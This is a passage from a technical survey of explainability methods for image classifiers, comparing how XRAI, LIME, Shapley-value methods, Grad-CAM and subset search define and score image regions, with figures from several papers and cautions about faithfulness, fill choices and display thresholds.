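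Because SWAG and XRAI also differ in their pixel scores and in how they rank segments, comparing the three versions of SWAG, which differ only in their borders, is a better test of segmentation. Gradient borders help SWAG in the deletion test. They also help LIME, whose score with 50 segments on VGG16 improved from 0.107 with colour borders to 0.082 with gradient borders. After retraining, however, the advantage disappears, and the gradient-only version of SWAG is slightly worse than the one with colour borders.

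The deletion test seems to favour precise maps. The pixel map from guided backpropagation has the best deletion scores in the table, but after retraining on dogs it does worse than a map that ranks pixels by their distance from the centre of the image. Hartley and colleagues also chose the weights $w_c$ and $w_g$ based on deletion scores on one of the test datasets. Gradient borders may well isolate the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, but there is little sign that they capture more of the information it needs to classify the image.

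The choice of pixel scores mattered more than the choice of borders. With colour borders on ResNet50, replacing guided backpropagation with the plain gradient worsened the deletion score from 0.119 to 0.190, about the same as using an edge detector (0.188). The pixel map is therefore probably the first thing to look at when improving a gradient-based region map.

### Regions from the network's inner layers

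Boubekki and colleagues take the borders from the network's activations, the outputs of its inner layers. They enlarge the activations from several depths to a common size, so that each pixel has a list of numbers describing how the network represents that spot. They scale the lists so that no layer dominates, then sort the pixels into a chosen number of clusters, often five. A cluster can contain separate segments, such as a monkey's white tail and the white fur on its back in one photograph.

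Activations from early layers give borders that follow edges and changes of colour, while deeper layers give simpler, more abstract regions. In the photograph with the car, one setting with five clusters put the person and the wheels in the same segment, whereas ten clusters put the person in a separate segment. Boubekki and colleagues infer that the person matters less to this network than the wheels do.

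They also clustered the activations from all the bird training images together. One cluster contained heads, tails, eyes and, in one photograph, a watermark. This suggests that the network represents the watermark in much the same way as parts of a bird, which segmenting the images by colour could not have revealed.

Boubekki and colleagues averaged XRAI's scores over these activation-based segments, which made its maps match the birds better. They measured how often the overlap between a box derived from the map and a human-drawn box covered at least 70% of the boxes' combined area. With ResNet18, this rate rose from 6.0% to 11.3%, but only to 6.2% when they used SLIC segments instead. With VGG16, it rose from 18.1% to 32.9%, while SLIC segments lowered it to 15.3%.

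Those results concern plausibility. To test faithfulness, Boubekki and colleagues masked pixels in order of attribution, lowest first. A good map should keep the class score high for longer. Integrated gradients (IG) scored 47.7 without segments, 46.9 with activation-based segments and 42.1 with SLIC. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 25.1 without segments, 61.3 with activation-based segments and 69.3 with SLIC. By this measure, segments based on the network's activations were not consistently more faithful than segments based on colour.

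For one photograph, masking the bird first gave the best score because the network still recognised the bird's silhouette. Boubekki and colleagues therefore doubt that the score is a good guide to faithfulness.

Activation-based segments also have practical drawbacks. The clustering starts from random centres, so the borders change somewhat from run to run, and vision transformers produce many stray fragments. Deterministic clustering avoids the randomness but takes much more computation.

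### Masks from Segment Anything

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) use SAM masks as the segments for LIME, a method they call DSEG-LIME. They prompt SAM with a 32-by-32 grid of points, discard masks smaller than 500 pixels, and arrange the rest in a tree, with parts below the objects that contain them. They then assign any gaps to the nearest mask and use LIME to score the top level of the tree. The user can then split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and score again.

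They tested the method on 100 selected images with the classifier EfficientNetB4, and tuned four older algorithms to give about as many segments as SAM, which gave about 21 per image. Each explanation consisted of up to three top segments. In the table, "removal" is the number of images out of 100 whose predicted class changed when the explanation was removed. "Preservation" is the number that kept their class when only the explanation was left. The ratings, from 1 to 5, come from 87 people who compared the explanations for 20 of the images.

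| Segments | Average rating | Removal | Preservation | Share of image in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM masks | 4.16 | 72 | 77 | 0.17 |
| Graph method | 3.25 | 43 | 71 | 0.12 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 39 | 74 | 0.15 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 44 | 79 | 0.12 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 33 | 68 | 0.12 |

Participants strongly preferred the SAM masks, choosing them as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. The survey measured plausibility, because it asked which picture best explained the predicted concept. Its ratings were a poor guide to faithfulness, since the watershed segments came second to last with participants but first in preservation.

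SAM's large lead in removal is harder to interpret. It can't be only because SAM's explanations cover more of the image. When Knab and colleagues tested the newer SAM 2 on 50 of the images, it still led SLIC by 34 to 21, though the areas were nearly equal (0.16 and 0.15). A more likely reason is that a SAM mask removes a whole object, while three SLIC segments may leave half of it visible. Removing a whole dog would change almost any dog classifier's prediction, whichever part of the dog the classifier relies on.

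The results for smaller parts fit this reading. When the method split the top objects, its lead over SLIC in removal shrank to 45 against 39, and it fell behind SLIC in preservation, 63 against 74. Another test removed segments one by one until the class changed, and lower scores were better. Plain LIME scored 1.12 with SAM masks and 0.81 with SLIC. Three other versions of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with SAM masks, so the result depends heavily on which version ranks the masks.

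Segments that cover whole objects can also be too coarse to show what an engineer wants to know. Knab and colleagues explain a network's classification of a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which it labeled a zebra. Their map marks the whole animal at the top level and highlights the striped parts only after the animal is split into smaller segments. For the husky on the snow, whole objects would be enough to separate the dog from the background, but not to tell whether the classifier relied on the ears or the fur.

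SAM masks made the explanations clearly more plausible, but the evidence that the masks also made them more faithful is mixed. SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. It returned a single segment for a photograph of a hermit crab on similarly coloured sand, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable segments.

### Text boxes on scanned documents

Segments suited to the subject have helped most clearly on documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied LIME on scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories it often confused. They compared SLIC and Quickshift (another algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position) with grids and with boxes that text-recognition software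 drew around the text.

Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME, which masks segments at random. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
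| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |

Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores, but adding the rest of the page as a single region makes both far worse. Masking turns regions black, and blackening the paper probably disrupts the network whatever happens to the text. SLIC's segments include the paper, so the text boxes' lead over SLIC may come partly from a difference in what the test masks. The 4 by 4 grid, which covers the whole page as SLIC does, is better than SLIC at insertion and worse at deletion.

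Agreement depends partly on the number of regions. As Telnoff and colleagues made the grid around the text boxes finer, agreement fell to 0.615, below SLIC's. The number of regions matters less for XRAI, which doesn't sample masks at random.

A known fault in the data provides more convincing evidence. Many pages carry an identification code that reveals their category, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding the codes substantially lowered classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME ranked the code first on 15 when it used text boxes as regions. When it used SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39, so an analyst would almost certainly have missed it. SLIC had merged the code with the paper around it, causing the same dilution as in the logo example.

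The sample is biased because Telnoff and colleagues checked SLIC's ranking only for pages where the text boxes had already ranked the code first. They don't report how often the reverse happened. Still, there is independent evidence that classifiers use these codes, so the better-fitting regions probably made the explanation more faithful here.

### Images that suit XRAI badly

Google Cloud warns against using XRAI on low-contrast images such as X-rays. It also warns against using it on very tall or very wide images, such as panoramas, without giving a reason, and on very large images because they may slow the computation down.

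In a low-contrast image, the graph method can merge a faint lesion with the surrounding tissue if just one pair of adjacent pixels across the lesion's outline has nearly equal values.

The trouble with panoramas may come from resizing. Many classifiers take square images, so software might shrink a picture of 2,000 by 500 pixels to 224 by 224. XRAI's 5-pixel dilation then corresponds to about 45 pixels of the original horizontally but only 11 vertically, and objects become too narrow to separate. Cutting the panorama into square pieces avoids the distortion, but each piece then gets its own prediction and map.

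A very large image tends to have more segments, and the number of densities that XRAI's full loop computes grows with the square of the number of segments. Going from 300 segments to 3,000 raises the number of densities from about 45,000 to 4.5 million. Shrinking the image to the classifier's input size before segmenting it avoids most of this extra computation.

Text and thin structures such as cracks, wires and blood vessels also need care because dilation adds many surrounding pixels to their regions. A line 1 pixel wide and 100 pixels long grows to about 1,200 pixels after dilation, so the line is only about 8% of its region. Even strong attributions on the line can therefore give the region a modest density. A pixel map is a better choice for such images, unless the analyst can supply suitable regions, such as text boxes.

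Drawing the segment borders over the image before looking at any scores reveals many of these problems. Warning signs include a segment that covers most of the picture, a segment that contains both the object and its background, and a small feature of interest with no border of its own.

### Repeating the map with other segments

A ranking that depends on one segmentation is weak evidence about the classifier, so XRAI is worth repeating with another. This takes little extra computation because the analyst can keep the pixel map, which doesn't depend on the segments, and rerun only the segmentation and the ranking loop. SLIC is a sensible second choice for photographs because its segments differ so much in shape from those of the graph method, and a coarse grid can serve as a third. Each segmentation should have a similar number of segments, or the maps may differ just because one is finer.

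Regions from different segmentations don't correspond one to one, so the analyst has to compare the maps using their pixels. One way is to take the top 10% of pixels in each map and measure how much they overlap. Another is to outline the relevant areas by hand, such as the dog and the snow, and compare their average scores in each map. If the snow scores higher than the dog with all three segmentations, the result doesn't depend on where the borders lie. If this happens with only one, the analyst should look for a segment that mixes snow with part of the dog.

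Agreement across segmentations doesn't rule out a fault in the pixel map, since all the runs use the same map. If black and white baselines understate the attributions of the grey fur, for example, they will do so with every segmentation. Checking for that requires a new pixel map with a different baseline.

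## Scoring regions by masking them or by reading inner layers

XRAI scores a region by summing pixel gradients, but the sum may not match how much removing the region changes the class score. Masking methods measure that change directly by hiding some regions, running the classifier again and comparing the class scores. They need no gradients, so they work even on a model that runs on someone else's server. However, they take many runs and feed the classifier photographs with holes in them. Grad-CAM avoids both problems by using one of the network's inner layers, but its maps are much coarser.

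### Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly one learned feature is present at each place. For a 224 by 224 photograph, ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM combines them into one map:

1. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$ for every cell of every feature map $A^k$.
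2. Average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get that map's weight.
3. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative values to 0.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This takes one run and one gradient, while XRAI takes about 200 gradients. In ResNet-50 it also has a property like completeness. If $S_c$ is the logit and the negative values are kept, the cells add up exactly to the logit minus a constant, because after the last convolutional layer the network only averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages.

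Each cell covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't separate a husky's nose from its muzzle. A cell's value can also depend on much of the rest of the photograph, because earlier layers mix information between neighbouring areas. A bright cell over the snow shows that evidence for "wolf" ended up there, but some of that evidence may have come from the adjacent fur.

*CTC* (Contribution To Classification) also works inside the network. It takes its regions from a modified version of Segment Anything (SAM) and scores them with a modified forward pass, in which only some of the activations continue through the network and a scaling step keeps the signal from fading.

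### LIME

LIME, the method that marked the snow in the husky experiment, treats the classifier as a black box. It cuts the photograph into segments, makes many copies with a random selection of segments hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

$$y \approx b + \sum_s w_s x_s$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $x_s$ is 1 if segment $s$ is visible and 0 if hidden, and the coefficient $w_s$ is the segment's attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues gave more weight to copies that resemble the original photograph, while the version Pihlgren and Främling tested weights all copies equally.

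RISE is simpler still. It scores a segment by the average class score of the copies in which that segment is visible.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, the regions are the players and the class score is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. The value of region $i$ among $n$ regions is

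$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k,\ i\notin S}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average gain from revealing region $i$, over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed. The values add up to the score of the full photograph minus that of the fully masked one. In the cat and dog example, the Shapley values are 0.8 and −0.2, the same as IG's attributions.

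An exact calculation needs the score of every subset. That is about a million runs for 20 regions and $10^{15}$ for 50, so practical methods use a sample. Kernel SHAP fits the same linear model as LIME but weights each copy by

$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

where $k$ is the number of visible regions. With these weights, the coefficients tend towards the Shapley values. The weights are extremely uneven. With 49 segments, a copy with one segment hidden has a weight of 1/49, and a copy with 24 visible has a weight of about $10^{-15}$.

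Pihlgren and Främling measured the effect of the number of runs. The table reports the score difference used in their comparison of segmentations, in percentage points, where higher is better. The masks hid each segment with probability one half.

| Model runs per image | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

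LIME's linear model has 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 segments plus a constant, so 50 runs are barely enough to fit it and LIME does badly. It catches up by 400 runs, and using ten to twenty times as many improves it little. Hiding one segment at a time also takes about 50 runs and scored 13.3, regardless of the formula used to convert the results into attributions. Kernel SHAP's theory gives more weight to copies with very few or very many segments hidden, but when those were sampled first, it scored only 17.3 at 400 runs.

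### Two regions that count only together

XRAI's region sums don't distinguish the earlier classifier, whose "wolf" score is 1 if both grey fur and snow are visible and 0 otherwise, from one that needs only one of them. The sums are 0.5 in both cases. Masking methods that average over subsets can't distinguish the two classifiers either.

| Measure for each region | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
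| Score gained by showing it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Score lost by hiding it alone | 1 | 0 |
| LIME coefficient, all four masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME's fitted constants differ, at −0.25 when both regions are needed and +0.25 when either is enough, but a heat map doesn't display them. In both cases, the linear model is wrong by 0.25 on every mask. An analyst who checked the size of these errors could tell that the regions interact, but not how.

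LIME's coefficient for a region depends on how much of the image the masks hide. When both regions are needed, the coefficient equals the share of copies in which the other region is visible. If the masks keep each region visible in 90% of copies, the coefficient is 0.9 when both regions are needed and 0.1 when either is enough. With light masking, the coefficient is therefore close to the effect of hiding only that region.

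The two methods also give different scores when more regions have to appear together. If five regions are all necessary, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. LIME with half the regions hidden gives each only 0.0625, because the other four are all visible in one copy out of 16. LIME's sampling noise can easily obscure evidence spread over many segments.

Showing each region alone and hiding each region alone takes only $2n + 2$ runs for $n$ regions, or 100 runs for 49 regions. Neither measurement is a complete explanation, but keeping them separate preserves a distinction that is lost in the averages. If hiding the snow removes the "wolf" prediction and showing only the snow doesn't produce it, the prediction depends on the snow together with something else.

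### Explain Any Concept

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) combined Shapley values with masks from SAM. They estimated each mask's value from random subsets of the masks, but found that running ResNet-50 on every subset took more than 24 hours per image, so they trained a small substitute network for each image. The substitute's input is a list of ones and zeros marking which masks are visible, and its output passes through an unchanged copy of ResNet-50's last layer. ResNet-50 only has to score enough masked images to train the substitute.

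In the insertion test on ImageNet, their method scored 83.4, while LIME, the best of the superpixel methods, scored 76.6. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the scores were 83.4 and 79.0. The lead was small in the deletion test, where lower is better, with 23.8 against 25.3 on ImageNet and 16.6 against 17.0 on COCO.

These comparisons change both the segments and the scoring. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the SAM masks and replaced only the substitute network. A linear model lowered the insertion score from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, but took 36 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 245. Without the copied last layer, the scores fell to 50.4 and 42.9. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the substitute rather than from SAM. However, the Shapley values describe the substitute, so their faithfulness to ResNet-50 depends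 on how well the substitute fits it.

### Shapley values on a tree of regions

SHAP's Partition Explainer, an older and widely used tool, reduces the number of runs by arranging the image in a tree. It cuts the image into halves, the halves into quarters and so on. When it splits a region into $T_1$ and $T_2$, it averages the contribution of $T_1$ with $T_2$ visible and with $T_2$ hidden:

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

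Here $i$ is a pixel in $T_1$, and $Q$ is the set of regions already visible. After $d$ rounds of splitting there are $2^d$ regions, each with $2^d$ combinations of visible neighbours, so the method needs on the order of $4^d$ runs. For 16 regions that is 256 runs, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values.

The straight cuts are a drawback, because it can take many of them to isolate a bird. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the photograph instead. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions for which this quantity is smallest:

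$$\text{(squared colour range)} \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

The colour term keeps areas of different colours separate, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. ShapBPT then starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the largest total value until it reaches its limit on runs. Unlike LIME, it can therefore subdivide a region that turns out to matter.

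This rule has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If one part of a region raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the total is zero, and ShapBPT may never split the region.

Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Their tasks included classification with ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, each on roughly 600 ImageNet photographs. ShapBPT consistently outperformed the version with straight cuts, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs. Two of their four quality scores measure overlap with human outlines, so they test plausibility. One experiment used an artificial model whose score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The right answer is known for this model, but its regions never interact, so the experiment doesn't test how ShapBPT handles joint evidence.

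### Searching for a set of regions

A ranking by average contribution can put two redundant regions at the top. Greedy subset search, which *Less is More* (2024) applied to image attribution, takes account of the regions it has already chosen. It tries every remaining region, adds the one that improves a score most, and repeats. A common choice of score rewards a set $S$ both for producing the prediction on its own and for destroying it when hidden:

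$$F(S) = v(S) + v(U) - v(U\setminus S)$$

where $U$ is the set of all regions. Each candidate takes two runs, so ranking 64 regions takes $2 \times (64 + 63 + \dots + 1) = 4{,}160$.

*Less is More* justifies the greedy approach by proving that its score is submodular, meaning that a region adds less as the chosen set grows. For such scores, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee doesn't apply to the two-sided score $F$, because a region adds exactly as much to an empty set as it does to the set of all other regions. If its contribution could only shrink as the set grew, it would have to stay constant, and $F$ would be a plain sum of region scores.

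The two-sided score also fails to distinguish the two wolf classifiers, because each region adds 1 to $F$ whether both regions are needed or either one is enough. The search already computes $v(S)$ and $v(U\setminus S)$ separately, so software could report both values without extra computation.

PhaseWin speeds up the search by retesting fewer regions at each step. In each round, it scores all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It shortlists regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the best one's, discards very weak ones, and leaves the rest for the next round. It then retests only the top of the shortlist until the gains fall off.

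Gu, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model, each cut into 50 SLIC segments. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a vision transformer. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between a region's visibility and the score.

| Method | Runs on CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Deletion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 |
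|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.335 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.243 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.793 | 0.145 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.767 | 0.156 |

PhaseWin halves the number of runs and loses about 3% of the insertion score on these two models. On a third, CLIP's convolutional ResNet-101, it loses about 8%. Both searches score far better than the other methods, but this lead is less informative because they choose regions by revealing and hiding them, which is also how the insertion and deletion tests score them.

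The paper also proves that the computation PhaseWin needs grows only linearly with the number of regions. The proof assumes that regions form a few groups and that the first region chosen from a group contributes nearly all of the group's value. With the two-sided score, the second assumption can't hold for a group of two or more regions. It would require a region to add a lot to an empty set and almost nothing to the set of all the other regions, but the score's symmetry makes these two amounts equal. The measured reductions in computation don't depend on the proof, but they might not grow as it predicts when images have many more regions.

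### Starting the search with a group

A search that scores a set of regions only by what it achieves on its own can't detect joint evidence while it is still testing single regions. If a classifier needs both fur and snow to predict "wolf", either one alone leaves the score at 0, just as an irrelevant region would. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways to start with several regions at once.

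CoPAIR merges 64 small regions into 16 larger ones, scores each alone, and then tests every pair among the best 14. That takes 16 + 91 = 107 runs. TRACE looks for a set of exactly eight small regions. In each of five rounds, it samples 32 such sets, keeps the best seven, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next sample. That takes 5 × 32 = 160 runs. Either result can serve as the start of a greedy search.

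Starting greedy search from TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 0.841 to 0.848 on ResNet-101. Starting from CoPAIR worked better on CLIP's ResNet-101, where the score rose from 0.668 to 0.704, but slightly lowered the score on the ordinary ResNet-101. Starting from random sets of regions did not help.

Deletion scores got worse, rising with TRACE from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP's version. This makes sense because TRACE and CoPAIR choose regions that produce the prediction, without checking whether hiding those regions would change it. If the rest of the image contains enough evidence, the model still makes the same prediction.

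Gu, Wang and colleagues also suggest using the small set as the explanation, without ranking the other regions. But which regions are chosen depends heavily on the size of the set. The four highest-ranked regions in TRACE's sets of eight shared, on average, only 43% of their members with the sets it found when set to find only four. A photograph may contain many small sets that are enough for the prediction, so one such set isn't necessarily the only evidence the classifier used.

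### Superpixels with a confidence level

A user may want to know how much of a ranked map to keep. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to control an error rate. The procedure works with any pixel map:

1. Collect calibration images (936 to 3,188 in their experiments) and compute a pixel map for each.
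2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the classifier still predicts the same class from the selected superpixels alone. A superpixel is selected if enough of its pixels reach the threshold.
3. Choose a threshold no higher than those of 95% of the calibration images.
4. Apply this threshold to new images.

The selected superpixels should then preserve the predicted class for at least 95% of new images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values in a single forward pass.

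| Dataset | Share of image selected | Class preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 24% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 96.0% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 57% | 90.5% |
| Cards | 66% | 97.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 95% | 92.7% |

Four of the six datasets fall short of the promised 95%, and the gap for the pet photographs is too large to be due to chance. Lowering the threshold below an image's own only adds superpixels. The proof assumes this is safe, but the added superpixels can change the prediction, for instance by revealing a dog next to the cat. The 95% is therefore better read as a target, and users should check it on separate images.

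A map is also less informative when it selects more of the image. For Flowers 102, keeping the prediction takes nearly the whole photograph. With Kernel SHAP instead of FastSHAP, the selected area averaged at least 94% of the image on every dataset. Superpixels did better than single pixels on Animals 10, where selecting single pixels took 30% of the image and preserved the class only 86.9% of the time.

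### What to put in the hole

Every masking method has to fill the hidden regions with something, and Alkhatib and Lowry describe three options. A fixed colour is simple, but the classifier may not have been trained on photographs with a flat grey patch, so its score may drop because of the patch itself. Random values drawn independently of the visible part also produce unnatural images. Values drawn to fit the visible part look natural but require a generative model.

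Natural fillings can also make the map less faithful. Suppose every wolf in the data stands on snow, and the classifier uses only the snow. If an analyst hides the snow and a generator fills the gap to match the wolf, the generator will probably produce snow again. The "wolf" score then stays high even though only the animal's original pixels remain, so the animal gets credit although the classifier ignores it. A plain filling looks artificial but is often better for finding out what a classifier uses.

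The fill colour matters for the same reason as IG's baseline, and a white or blurred fill could make the snow look unimportant. Masking once with grey and once with black takes twice as many runs as using one colour, but it shows whether the result depends on the fill.

Grad-CAM avoids unnatural images because it uses only the original photograph, and it needs the least computation if the network's inner layers are accessible. XRAI also needs gradients, and the images along its path are unnatural, as masked copies are. A gradient takes roughly three times as long as a plain run, so XRAI's 200 gradients take about as long as running 600 masked copies. That many copies would be enough for LIME with 49 segments or for ShapBPT, but not for a greedy search over 50 regions.

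## What a region map shows and hides compared with a pixel map

XRAI averages the pixel attributions within each region. This often removes noise, but it can also remove the feature an analyst is looking for. The analyst can see what the averaging changed by comparing the region map with the pixel map.

### What the regions add

A region map fills in whole segments, whereas pixel attributions often lie along edges. Suppose a segment is 40 by 40 pixels, and only the outermost two pixels on each side have nonzero attributions, of 0.001 each. Those 304 pixels sum to 0.304, so the region map gives all 1,600 pixels the average, 0.00019. The filled shape is easier to see, but someone with only the region map might conclude that the classifier uses the object's colour or surface, whereas the pixel map would suggest that it uses the outline. However, the baseline can also cause an empty interior,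 as it did with the black beetle, so the pixel map isn't necessarily more reliable.

Averaging also removes areas where positive and negative scores cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues show the 5% of a photograph that scores highest for the class "balloon", once with integrated gradients (IG) and once with XRAI. Some areas with high pixel attributions are missing from the XRAI version because the attributions within them sum to nearly zero.

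Regions can also separate several objects. In the goldfinch photograph, XRAI marks one bird before the other because the first has a higher attribution density. The order doesn't show how much higher, or that the second bird was less necessary. If one goldfinch is enough for the classification, removing either bird alone would leave the result unchanged.

Another photograph shows two dogs of the class "Norfolk terrier". At a cut of 20%, the IG maps are grainy, and an edge detector marks more of the background than of the dogs. XRAI marks both dogs, and the network still predicts the right class when only the marked area is in focus. In pictures of snails and birds, Grad-CAM tended to mark a spot between the objects, which could lead an analyst to suspect that the background influenced the prediction.

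For a Sussex spaniel, Grad-CAM starts at one eye and grows outwards, while XRAI picks out both eyes and the snout separately. Kapishnikov and colleagues infer that the ears, eyes and snout matter most for identifying the breed. This is plausible, but the map isn't enough to confirm it, because XRAI ranks regions by attribution density, and the coat could rank lower yet contribute more to the score in total.

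The ranking is useful even when the top region is the expected one. If a husky ranks first and is enough for the model to classify the image correctly, an engineer may still want to know that the snow ranks second.

### What the averaging removes

All pixels in a region have the same value, so a region that covers a dog's face can't show whether the attributions came from the eyes or the muzzle. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* recommends XRAI for a high-level summary, such as the shape of a dog's face, and IG for finer detail.

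Negative evidence is easy to miss because XRAI ranks it last. Google's default colours run from yellow for the most influential regions to blue for the least, so a blue region may have counted slightly for the class, not at all, or against it. The default display highlights only positive attributions, but users can switch to negative ones, which Google suggests for debugging, or show both.

The colours are also relative, so every map has a most influential region, even if the evidence is weak. Suppose an analyst asks for a "wolf" map of a husky whose "wolf" score is 0.02, and the score is zero for both baseline images. The attributions add up to 0.02, but the map may still have a bright yellow patch and could look just like the map of a photograph with a score of 0.95. Printing the class score and each region's sum next to the map lets readers tell the two cases apart.

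### A watermark that drops in the ranking

Watermarks have misled real classifiers. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, cite a well-known case in which about 20% of the horse photographs in a training set had a watermark and the model learned to use it. XRAI could easily underrate such a mark because it is thin.

A stroke of 2 by 30 pixels, or 60 pixels, might have a total attribution of 0.12 for "horse". XRAI's 5-pixel dilation expands it to 12 by 40, or 480 pixels (about 460 if the dilation rounds the corners). If the added pixels have no attribution, the attribution density of the 480-pixel region is one eighth of the stroke's, down from 2.0 to 0.25 per thousand pixels.

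The table places this stroke in a 224 by 224 photograph with a small horse. The figures are illustrative, and the areas are given after dilation.

| Region | Pixels | Sum | Density per 1,000 pixels | Share of image so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 4.0% |
| Watermark stroke | 480 | 0.12 | 0.250 | 4.9% |
| Grass | 7,500 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 19.9% |
| Everything else | 40,196 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 100% |

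Without dilation, the stroke would rank first, with nearly seven times the horse's density, but dilation moves it to second place behind the horse. The horse contributes more to the score either way, so ranking it first isn't wrong. The watermark, however, shouldn't affect the score at all, and an analyst who looks only at the top region won't learn that it does. In the pixel map, the stroke would stand out as a thin bright line.

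The loss is smaller if the surrounding pixels also have attributions, as they may along a sharp edge. Another 0.06 in the added area would raise the density to 0.375 and rank the stroke first again. Lettering also loses less density than a single line. If identical strokes are side by side with gaps of 4 pixels, each dilated stroke includes half of each neighbour, and the density falls only fourfold.

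### How much of the map to display

The choice of threshold can decide whether anyone sees the watermark. If the display shows the top 4% of this photograph, only the horse appears, and the classifier seems sound. At 5%, the watermark appears too. At 20%, the grass also appears, and the classifier seems to depend heavily on the background, even though the horse and the watermark account for 92% of the total attribution and the extra area adds only about 6%. A caption that gives the share of attribution as well as the share of area would make this clear.

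Software defaults also affect the display. Google's example settings for IG hide attributions below the 70th percentile and above the 99.9th to reduce noise. For XRAI, Google recommends starting without clipping, and its example explicitly sets the limits to 0 and 100. But Google Cloud lists API defaults of 62 and 99.9, so a user who leaves the fields blank may lose the lower 62% of the map. The upper limit could also hide the highest-ranked region of a large image. In a map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the top 0.1% is 1,000 pixels, so a smaller region with the highest density would lie entirely above the limit.

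Showing a map at several thresholds makes the result depend less on any one of them. Low thresholds give broad maps and high ones give sparse maps, so *FAME* (2026), which introduces another attribution method, reports how well its maps overlap the labelled object at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The paper also notes that a classifier may not need every part of an object, so a sparse map with little overlap isn't necessarily a bad one.

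In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to check chest X-rays of people applying to move to the United States. For the classifier that detects abnormalities of any kind, they present XRAI and Grad-CAM maps of five abnormal X-rays and five normal ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The XRAI overlays use a fixed cutoff and include only regions that reach the 70th percentile.

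Such a cut highlights about 30% of every radiograph, whether the lungs are diseased or healthy. If a lesion covers 2% of the image, most of the highlighted area must lie outside it. Highlighting therefore doesn't show that a patch is abnormal. This matters because false alarms were common: on one outside test set, the classifier flagged 27% of the normal radiographs.

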